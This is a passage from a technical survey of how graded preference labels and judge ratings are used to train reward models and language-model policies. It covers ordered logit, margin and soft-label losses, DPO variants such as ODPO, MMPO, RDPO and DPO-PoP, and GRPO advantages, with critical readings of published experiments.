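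With ordered logit, it depends on the label. Suppose "slightly better" begins at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3. The loss for "slightly better" is lowest halfway between its two thresholds, at a gap of 1, and the loss for "better" is lowest at 2.25. "Significantly better" has no upper threshold, so the first term of its probability is 1:

$$P(\text{top label}) = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_K - g) = \sigma(g - \zeta_K)$$

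The loss is then −log σ(g − ζ<sub>K</sub>), which is the margin loss with the top threshold as the margin, so the two rows in the table are identical.

Ordered logit has the advantage that its threshold can be fitted to the data. The margin in the Llama 2 loss can't be fitted this way, because lowering the margin always reduces the loss, so training would lower the margin without limit. In ordered logit, lowering the top threshold also narrows the range for "better", which raises the loss on pairs with that label.

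Disagreement among raters also creates a target gap. In this invented example, 60 of 100 raters call A significantly better than B, and the other 40 call B slightly better than A. The table gives the gap that minimizes the total loss when "significantly better" has a margin and weight of 3 and a soft label of 0.95, and "slightly better" has a margin and weight of 1 and a soft label of 0.75.

| Loss | Gap in favor of A | Chance of preferring A implied by Bradley–Terry |
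|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 | 60% |
| Soft label | 0.71 | 67% |
| Scaled | 1.50 | 82% |
| Margin | 2.40 | 92% |

Only the plain loss recovers the share of raters who preferred A. The other three raise A's reward further because its supporters felt more strongly. A developer may want that, but the reward then no longer predicts how often people will choose a response.

### Graded labels as shares of a population

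In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object to how much information developers discard. They point out that Meta collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and threw away the pairs with weaker preferences. They propose using every label, including ties, with the soft-label loss.

The justification for these losses assumes that, when each label is a number between 0 and 1, the average over raters equals the share of the population that prefers A to B, whatever scale the raters use. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If raters can answer only 0 or 1, 80% answer 1. If they can also call a tie, worth 0.5, then 60% might answer 1 and 40% might call a tie, which also averages 0.8.

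The researchers call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition to guess the weight of an ox that Francis Galton described in 1907. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

Under this assumption, finer labels contain less random variation. In the example, the variance is 0.16 for the binary labels and 0.06 for the labels with ties, with the same average. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a better guarantee that a model's accuracy on the training data will carry over to new data. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and there may be none, for example if raters never use the middle option.

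The assumption is hard to accept for ordinary preference labels, because nearly everyone may prefer an answer that most of them would call only slightly better, as in the earlier example of a spelling mistake. The researchers suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The labels would then fit the theory better but would no longer measure the strength of a preference.

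The theory behind Galton's crowd also applies poorly to a panel of AI judges, because it depends on individual errors cancelling out, and AI judges tend to make the same errors.

### Testing finer labels

To test the theory, the researchers used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the probability that one response in a pair was better than the other. They treated these probabilities as the truth and generated labels from them on scales with two, three or five values. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on each kind of label in five runs. The table shows average accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

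| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three values | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five values | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On the same dataset, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding a third value raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three values to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. This resembles the calculation for grouping a normal distribution, where a third group also recovered much of what was lost with two.

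The test favored finer labels in two ways. The researchers generated the labels so that the assumption held exactly, and they drew the binary labels at random. If the large model gave A a 70% chance of being better, the binary label was B 30% of the time. A developer who binarizes stored ratings always chooses the response with the higher rating, so those labels don't contain this extra noise. The experiment shows the value of removing random noise from labels, but it doesn't show how much the strength of a preference adds when its direction is already consistent.

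In another test, the researchers kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and replaced some of the decisive pairs with ties. Both models were more accurate on the same dataset with 25%, 50% or 75% ties than with none. Results on RewardBench were mixed. Llama's accuracy was 76.6% without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% with these proportions of ties. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

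Ties had a much clearer effect on overconfidence. The researchers measured how far each small model's probabilities were from the large model's, using a penalty that is 0.69 for a model that always answers 50%. Without ties, Gemma's penalty was 6.48, so it was confidently wrong on many pairs. With 25% ties, the penalty fell to 0.60. This fits the earlier analysis of targets, because a tie has a target gap of 0, which stops the rewards from growing without limit.

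### Learned thresholds on human preferences

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margins, weights and soft labels in existing losses are arbitrary and aren't based on an explanation of how people choose a label. Liu and colleagues' assumption provides one for soft labels, but someone still has to set the values. Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether learning thresholds works better.

They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on two datasets of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The labels in both run from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. The researchers compared margin, scaled and soft-label losses with three losses that learn thresholds:

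- Symmetric ordered logit uses the same thresholds whichever response comes first.
- Asymmetric ordered logit learns separate thresholds for preferring the first and the second response.
- The all-threshold loss adds a separate penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on RewardBench, with the best result in each row in bold.

| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric ordered logit | Asymmetric ordered logit | All-threshold |
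|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |
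| Average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | **78.5** | 75.1 | 75.3 |

These are the results on RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs:

| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric ordered logit | Asymmetric ordered logit | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | **65.8** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | **64.7** | 58.0 | 60.1 |
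| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | **63.7** | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | **67.6** | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | **61.5** | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Average | 62.8 | 62.0 | 59.9 | **63.8** | 60.1 | 60.7 |

Symmetric ordered logit came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons and had the best average on both benchmarks, leading the next-best by just under 2 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench. It also beat the asymmetric version in 10 of 12 comparisons, so treating the two positions differently usually made results worse. Of the two older methods, scaled losses beat margins in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so neither was consistently better.

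Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be luck. Tests with corrupted labels give a rough idea of how much. The researchers trained Llama on HelpSteer2 after moving 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels one step up or down at random. RewardBench accuracy was 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% respectively, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Corrupting every label can't really be better than corrupting three-quarters of them, so a difference of nearly 4 points can apparently arise by chance. Most gaps between the best two methods in the tables are smaller than that.

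The same test casts doubt on how much the exact strength of a preference matters. Moving a label by one step can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. If accuracy hardly changes when every strength is off by one, performance on these benchmarks seems to depend mainly on the direction and approximate strength of the preferences. The researchers say the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias, but their shifts went up and down equally often, so there was little to absorb. Replacing half the labels with random ones, which can reverse preferences, lowered accuracy to 75.7%.

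The main tables also leave out the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They compare ways of using the strength with each other, not with ignoring it.

### How well the model predicts strength

Because ordered logit gives a probability for every label, it can predict how strong a rater's preference will be. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the symmetric version predicted the exact label about 55% of the time on HelpSteer3's validation data and came within one step about 85% of the time. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. The paper's introduction gives only the higher within-one-step figure. The two results don't contradict each other, since the datasets differ, but within-one-step accuracy of about 85% may not hold on new data.

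Always guessing a tie would give the exact label for about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2's preference data and come within one step of it for about 55%, based on the label shares reported by Wang and colleagues. Ordered logit was clearly better than this, though its advantage on the exact label was modest.

The researchers also trained models with margin, scaled and soft-label losses, then fitted thresholds to the models' rewards. These models came within one step on only 37% to 49% of the test pairs, and the researchers conclude that the thresholds and rewards have to be learned together. But always guessing a tie would have done better, which suggests that something went wrong with the fitting.

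Overfitting is a likely cause. The researchers fitted the thresholds on pairs that the reward models had already been trained on five times. The margin model came within one step on 77.8% of those pairs but only 48.7% of the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on pairs that the models hadn't been trained on would give a fairer comparison.

### Are smaller errors really smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues did include the plain loss in one further test, where they trained Llama on HelpSteer2 with that loss and with symmetric ordered logit, then looked at the RewardBench pairs that each model ranked wrongly. The plain model made 433 errors and the ordered-logit model 282, which is 35% fewer. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response an average of 3.83 points above the better one. For ordered logit, the average was 0.50, which the researchers describe as an 87% reduction in the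 severity of errors.

The sizes of the models' errors can't be compared, because their rewards have different units, though the number of errors can be. Multiplying the plain model's rewards by 0.13 would also reduce its average error by 87%, without changing the ranking of any pair.

There is good reason to expect different units here. The researchers prove that if a model puts every training pair in the right category, multiplying the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small. Without it, the rewards kept growing in their training runs. The plain loss has no thresholds, so it has no such penalty.

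The researchers could have compared severity by dividing each error by the same model's typical reward gap. An error that is large relative to the model's other gaps would be a concern. Its raw size matters less, since developers can rescale rewards before using them for training. Meta did this for Llama 2, and the *Llama 2* paper describes the step as important for stability.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

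Comparisons of regression and Bradley–Terry training usually use different data for each, because regression trains on ratings and Bradley–Terry on preferences. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

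The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with the preference between them. But when the ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so direct comparison captured distinctions that the 5-point ratings had missed.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench. They trained some Bradley–Terry models directly from Llama and others from the regression model, which had already learned the helpfulness ratings. The table shows overall accuracy in percent.

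| Starting point | Regression on helpfulness | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The regression model | – | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss were about equally accurate, and combining the two kinds of data gave the best result. Further adjusting the model's weights raised accuracy to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of preferences. The margin loss is a counterexample, because it also used preference strength but did no better than the plain loss when training started from Llama.

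When training started from Llama, the scaled loss raised accuracy on the difficult chat questions from 80.3% with the plain loss to 83.5%, and on safety from 90.5% to 93.2%. But it lowered accuracy on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%.

These differences are all small. They are also harder to interpret because the researchers tried three learning rates for each loss, tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench, and reported the best score, which may have helped some losses more than others. Even without this selection, an accuracy of about 92% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point.

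The datasets were also not fully matched. The researchers dropped 10% of the pairs because annotators disagreed too much, and another 22% because they had no overall preference. This left 6,766 pairs for Bradley–Terry training. But regression can learn from both responses in a pair even when neither is preferred.

Filtering mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Restoring the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best combined model's accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, and also keeping outlying annotations lowered it to 92.3%. Raw agreement between annotators on the direction and strength of a preference was only moderate (weighted kappa 0.489), so some of the recorded strengths were probably noise.

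The researchers also ran a test that is especially relevant to developers who have only ratings. They continued training the regression model on preferences derived from the helpfulness ratings instead of the annotators' direct preferences. Accuracy went from 93.0% to 92.9%, whereas training on the direct preferences had raised it to 93.7%. Converting the ratings into pairs added nothing to a model that had already learned from them, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

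Regression also makes it easier to set a cutoff. Its rewards usually stay within the 0–4 range of the ratings, so a reward near 3 means "mostly helpful". The best Bradley–Terry model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a reward of −15 was equally likely to belong to the better or the worse response. Someone could use such rewards to choose the best of ten answers to a prompt, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough. The problem may vary by model, since Meta found that the rewards from its pairwise training were generally in line with human ratings on a 7-point scale.

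### Later data and AI ratings

*HelpSteer3-Preference* extended this line of work to more than 40,000 human-labeled samples, including coding and multilingual tasks. Its reward models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, while none of Afsharrad and colleagues' models exceeded 67.6%. Their models were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model Nvidia used for HelpSteer2-Preference, and the gap may have several causes besides the loss.

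Developers without strength labels can also set margins automatically. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts each margin according to the reward model's confidence and reports better accuracy. These margins are cheaper than human annotation, but they add no information about how strongly a rater preferred one response to the other.

Most of the evidence above comes from human labels. Liu and colleagues used labels from a reward model, but these were simulated probabilities, not scores from a judge with a rubric. Cui and colleagues used the differences between GPT-4's scores to train their UltraFeedback reward model, so the approach is practical with AI ratings. That doesn't show how much it helps, and the results from human labels may not carry over, because AI ratings have different faults.

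One problem with setting the margin to the difference between two ratings is that 5 against 4 gets the same margin as 3 against 2, although the steps of a judge's scale may be unequal. Ordered logit can learn that a two-point difference reflects more than twice the reward gap of a one-point difference. But if its labels are rating differences, it still puts 5 against 4 and 3 against 2 in the same category.

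Judges may also differ in how readily they call something "significantly better", so a developer who combines several judges may need separate thresholds for each.

An AI judge's verdict probabilities can serve directly as soft labels, which avoids choosing a probability for each strength of preference by hand. A 65% chance that A is better gives a target gap of 0.62. But the probability measures the judge's certainty, and a judge that reasons first is often almost certain. A 99% probability gives a target gap of 4.6, even if the judge would rate the difference as trivial.

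Regression has the opposite weakness to pairwise losses, because it keeps differences in severity between judges. If a strict judge rates the medical answers and a lenient one rates the poetry, the reward model will learn to give poems higher rewards. Training on pairs of answers to the same prompt, rated by the same judge, avoids this error, as does correcting the ratings for severity before training.

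## Training a policy directly on graded scores

Developers use a reward model to train the policy, the language model that people will use. They can also train the policy on preferences or ratings without a reward model, and they face the same choice of whether to keep or discard score differences.

### How DPO works

Reinforcement learning usually tries to raise the reward while keeping the policy close to a reference model, which is the version it started from. A constant, β, sets how strongly training discourages drifting away. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used a known solution to this problem to develop direct preference optimization (DPO). For the best possible policy, the reward of a response y satisfies

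$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and c is the same for every response to a prompt. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. Since c cancels when we subtract one reward from another, the implied gap between the preferred response, w, and the other one, l, is

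$$g = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

DPO puts this gap into the plain Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(g). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 20 times as likely and the other response half as likely. The gap is then 0.1 × ln(40), or 0.37, which implies a 59% chance of preferring the first response. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every gap is 0 at the start of training.

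Plain DPO treats a pair of responses scored 5 and 4 the same as a pair scored 5 and 2. Three research groups have changed the loss to include the difference between the two scores, written as m below.

### Adding an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the gap, as Meta's margin loss does for reward models. Their method, ODPO, usually takes the logarithm of the score difference:

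$$L_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma(g - \alpha \log m)$$

The constant α sets the strength of the offset and was 1 in the main experiments. The derivation assumes that each implied reward has noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such rewards follows a logistic distribution, so σ(g − α log m) is the probability that the noisy gap exceeds the offset. The formula treats the scores as exact.

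Because ODPO uses the logarithm of the score difference, it gives near-ties less weight as well as widening the gaps between clearly different responses. A one-point difference gives an offset of 0, which is plain DPO, and a three-point difference gives 1.10. A difference of 0.1 gives −2.3, and at the start of training such a pair has less than a fifth of the influence it would have in DPO. The lower weight on near-ties can't explain all of ODPO's benefit, because ODPO also beat DPO when the researchers used the score difference without the logarithm.

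None of the tests of ODPO used an AI judge's ratings for training. Two of them used scores from classifiers, one rating film reviews for positive sentiment and the other rating texts for toxicity. With 5,000 pairs of film reviews, ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs between earning a high reward and staying close to the reference model. With 7,500 pairs, it produced 66% of them.

The third test used summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. GPT-4 compared the two trained models' summaries of 100 posts at five temperatures, and ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts, only the 62% is clearly different from an even split, so the evidence from human ratings is weak.

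### Setting a target probability

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, apply the soft-label loss to DPO's gap and calculate each label from the score difference:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) sets the target reward gap between two responses to γm, where m is the difference between their ratings. With a γ of 0.5, ratings of 5 and 4 give a target probability of 62% that the higher-rated response is preferred, and ratings of 5 and 2 give 82%. MMPO assumes that rating differences are proportional to reward differences. It allows for noise in the choice between two responses, but not for errors in the ratings.

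The researchers tested MMPO on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings, and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies with scores based on users' votes. The table shows the trained models' MT-Bench scores.

| Model | Training scores | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GPT-4's ratings | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4's ratings | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's ratings | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | Reddit votes | 5.13 | 5.57 |
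| Gemma 7B | Reddit votes | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On RewardBench, training on GPT-4's ratings with MMPO instead of DPO raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.3% for Gemma 2B, from 73.0% to 75.6% for Gemma 7B and from 71.8% to 72.7% for Llama. The gains were much larger with votes than with AI ratings.

Gemma 7B scored only 7.12 when every pair had the same soft label, whether the researchers reduced the certainty by 0.1 or by 0.2. This suggests that the differences between labels help, not just their softness. MMPO also seemed to reduce overfitting. In the third pass through the data, DPO's implied gaps grew sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's score rose. But Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for the MT-Bench scores, and GPT-4 rated both the training data and the final answers.

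### Using the rating gap itself

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose two main methods. The first, RDPO, adds the rating to the reward that the policy should maximize, which leads to this loss:

$$L_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(g - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1} m\right)$$

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. RDPO makes no statistical assumption about errors in the ratings. In the main experiments, β and β₁ were both 0.1, so the offset equaled the rating gap. With these settings, the loss is the same as ODPO's without the logarithm, although the two groups derived it differently.

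The second method, ML-RDPO, assumes that the rating gap equals the true reward gap plus normally distributed noise with a variance of V. It adds a regression term to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(g) + \frac{(m-g)^2}{2V}$$

The derivation also assumes that, for a given pair of responses, errors in the ratings are independent of errors in the preference label. This assumption is plausible if one person chooses the better response and another rates both. It fails for UltraFeedback, where the label comes from the same ratings. If GPT-4 overrates a response, both the rating gap and the label can be wrong.

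The table compares the methods on two pairs, one rated 5 and 4 and the other rated 5 and 2. The slope is how strongly each loss widens the gap at the start of training, when g is 0. The table uses a γ of 0.5 for MMPO and the settings from the main experiments for the other methods.

| Loss | Slope, 5 against 4 | Slope, 5 against 2 | Target gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| ODPO | 0.50 | 0.75 | none |
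| MMPO | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| RDPO | 0.73 | 0.95 | none |
| ML-RDPO | 100.5 | 300.5 | about 1 and 3 |

ML-RDPO's slopes are so large because the researchers set V to 0.01, which implies that ratings are typically off by only a tenth of a point. The regression term then contributes 100 of the first pair's slope of 100.5, and the preference label contributes only 0.5.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the data needed. The known error bounds for preference-only methods grow exponentially with the largest possible reward, while the bound for ML-RDPO doesn't. This fits the earlier calculation that a win gives very little information about the size of a large gap. They also prove that RDPO has about the same guarantee as DPO even with bad ratings, provided the user chooses β₁ to match the ratings' accuracy. Users rarely know that accuracy, so in practice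 they have to tune β₁.

The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GPT-4's UltraFeedback ratings, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two tests, an older method that also uses ratings came first in one, and DPO came first in none. The researchers tried five values each of β₁ and V on one of the models, so some of the advantage on that model may come from tuning.

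They also swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With a β₁ of 0.1, the swaps hardly affected RDPO's performance. With a β₁ of 0.025, which makes each rating point count four times as much, performance fell quickly. But this test changed only the ratings, not the preference labels. When a program derives the labels from an AI judge's ratings, swapping the ratings also reverses the label.

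ML-RDPO doesn't need a rating for every pair. It did better than DPO even with ratings for only half of the pairs.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that rating gaps are too noisy to serve as margins. Two raters may agree about which response is better and still use the scale differently. They propose showing the rater two preferences and asking which is stronger, for example whether A's advantage over D is larger than A's advantage over B. The two preferences can also come from different prompts.

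Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the policy's current gap for the weaker preference as the offset for the stronger one:

$$L_{\text{PoP}} = -\log \sigma(g_{\text{strong}} - g_{\text{weak}})$$

The researchers treat g_weak as a fixed number during training, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also limit the offset to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the loss was unstable otherwise. The method needs only the order of two gaps, so it doesn't assume that the steps on a rating scale are equal.

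There were two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. In the balanced version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one, while in the random version, strong preferences do so more often. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B trained on UltraFeedback, averaged over six runs. The first column of figures is the share of test pairs that the policy's implied rewards ranked correctly. The wins against DPO are based on scores from a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

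| Method | Test pairs | RewardBench | Wins against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rating gap as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss scaled by rating gap | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

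The random version of DPO-PoP did best on everything except ordering the test pairs correctly. The balanced version ordered many more of them correctly, mostly because it did better on weak preferences, but it wrote worse answers. Fitting weak preferences too well may therefore make a chatbot worse.

However, the researchers worked out which preference was stronger from the same UltraFeedback ratings, so the new labels added no information and DPO-PoP must have gained from how it used the ratings. These results therefore don't show that rating gaps are too noisy. It may have helped that the random version emphasizes strong preferences, and that the researchers left out comparisons between preferences whose rating gaps differed by less than one point.

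The table is good evidence for using rating gaps. The policy trained with the gap as a margin beat plain DPO in 61.3% of comparisons, which is within error of DPO-PoP's 62.4%. Scaling the loss by the gap worked less well here, although it had worked better than a margin for Nvidia's reward models.

A second test was closer to real use. GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of preferences from a sample of 5,000 and picked the stronger one in each pair. DPO-PoP then beat plain DPO 65% of the time, while the method that used the rating gap as the margin beat it 58% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO-PoP scored 12.4% and the rating-gap method scored 11.8%. On RewardBench both scored 73.5%, slightly below plain DPO's 73.9%. These results have no margins of error. They suggest that an AI judge can usefully compare preferences, but this requires extra judgments. A developer who already has ratings can get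 much of the benefit by using the gaps between them, as long as a wrong rating doesn't affect training too much.

### Filtering pairs by score gap

A simpler way to use score differences is to drop pairs with similar scores and train on the rest with ordinary DPO. In *COIG-P*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for a dataset of about a million Chinese preference pairs, using scores from eight language models. To choose the minimum score gap, they took 1,000 prompts, filtered the pairs at different thresholds and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. Scores on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, generally rose as the threshold increased to 2.0 and then declined.

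A low threshold lets in pairs where the judges may have picked the wrong winner. Raising it leaves less data, which may explain the decline. The best threshold could therefore be higher for a larger dataset, and it also depends on the judges and their scale. Wu and colleagues tested the threshold on only one model.

Kim and colleagues got the opposite result when they filtered UltraFeedback for Gemma 7B. DPO scored 7.40 on MT-Bench when trained on all the pairs, 6.93 without the pairs with equal scores, 7.03 with only score gaps above 1, and 7.07 with only gaps above 2. Removing the equal-score pairs cut just 6% of the data but lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.47 points, far more than MMPO gained on the same ratings. Such a large effect from so few pairs may be partly chance.

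Filtering out pairs with similar ratings also changes what the policy can learn. If responses A, B, C and D are rated 5, 4, 4 and 2, and only pairs at least two points apart are kept, D is the rejected response in every remaining pair. The policy learns to avoid a bad answer but gets no direct training signal about how an excellent answer differs from a good one. A loss that gives less weight to small gaps, instead of discarding them, keeps some of that signal.

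A developer might also want the policy to imitate both of two responses rated 9 and 8, but neither of two rated 3 and 2, even though the ratings in each pair differ by one point. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings themselves to distinguish these cases. On a 1–10 scale, when both responses score at least 7, the method only trains the policy to imitate the better one, and when both score below 4, it only makes the worse one less likely. Cutoffs can thus show whether both responses are good or bad, which a preference label leaves out, but the developer has to choose the two cutoffs.

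### Judge scores as rewards

In the methods so far, the responses and their ratings usually exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses during training and a judge can score each one. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the program converts each reward r into an advantage:

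$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For the ratings 5, 4, 4 and 2, the mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation is 1.09, so response A, which was rated 5, has an advantage of (5 − 3.75)/1.09, or 1.15.

The table shows the advantages that different judges and cutoffs would produce. The first row uses the original example's latent qualities, which a real judge can't report.

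| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent quality: 1.6, 1.4, 0.6, −0.8 | 0.95 | 0.74 | −0.11 | −1.59 |
| Ratings: 5, 4, 4, 2 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −1.61 |
| Judge one point stricter: 4, 3, 3, 1 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −1.61 |
| Judge one point more lenient: 5, 5, 5, 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Compressed ratings: 3.8, 3.4, 3.4, 2.6 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −1.61 |
| Compressed and rounded: 4, 3, 3, 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
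| Cutoff at 4: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Cutoff at 4, stricter judge: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Subtracting the mean removes a judge's severity, and dividing by the standard deviation removes uniform compression of the scores. Neither step can undo rounding. B and C have the same advantage in every row except the first because their ratings were already equal. Severity cancels only when it doesn't push scores against the end of the scale. The lenient judge's ratings reach the top, so the advantages are the same as with a cutoff.

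With a cutoff at 4, training reinforces A, B and C equally, even though one of them is better than the other two. Normalization also can't correct for a judge's severity, because it happens after the cutoff, when the stricter judge has already failed B and C.

If all four responses pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If each response has an independent 90% chance of passing, a group of eight has a 43% chance of giving no signal, and a group of 16 has a 19% chance. This problem gets worse as the policy improves. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore recommends rewards that vary whenever responses differ in quality and that don't reduce partial credit to a binary result. The kind of stretch that Cole described also leaves the advantages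 unchanged when rewards are pass/fail.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences between graded scores. Expected scores of 4.02, 4.00, 4.01 and 3.99 give advantages of 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34, so differences that may be pure noise strongly affect the policy. The division also discards information about how the size of the gaps varies between prompts.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a way to handle uncertain scores. Two judges rate each response from 1 to 5. The method calculates each judge's expected score and gives more weight to the judge whose probabilities are more concentrated. If the two expected scores are too far apart, the method excludes the response from training.

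However, weighting by confidence can let differences in the judges' severity affect the combined scores again. Suppose a strict judge gives each of two responses a 3 and a lenient judge gives each a 4. If the strict judge has 80% of the weight for the first response and 20% for the second, the combined scores are 3.2 and 3.8, although each judge scored the two responses equally. Subtracting each judge's own group mean before combining the scores would prevent this.

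### Checklists in place of ratings

Instead of one rating, a judge can answer a list of yes-or-no questions about a response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. A language model writes a separate checklist for each prompt, with 7.5 criteria on average. For a question about treating severe acidosis, one criterion is that the response recommends about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A judge can check this more easily than it can decide whether an answer deserves a 7 or an 8.

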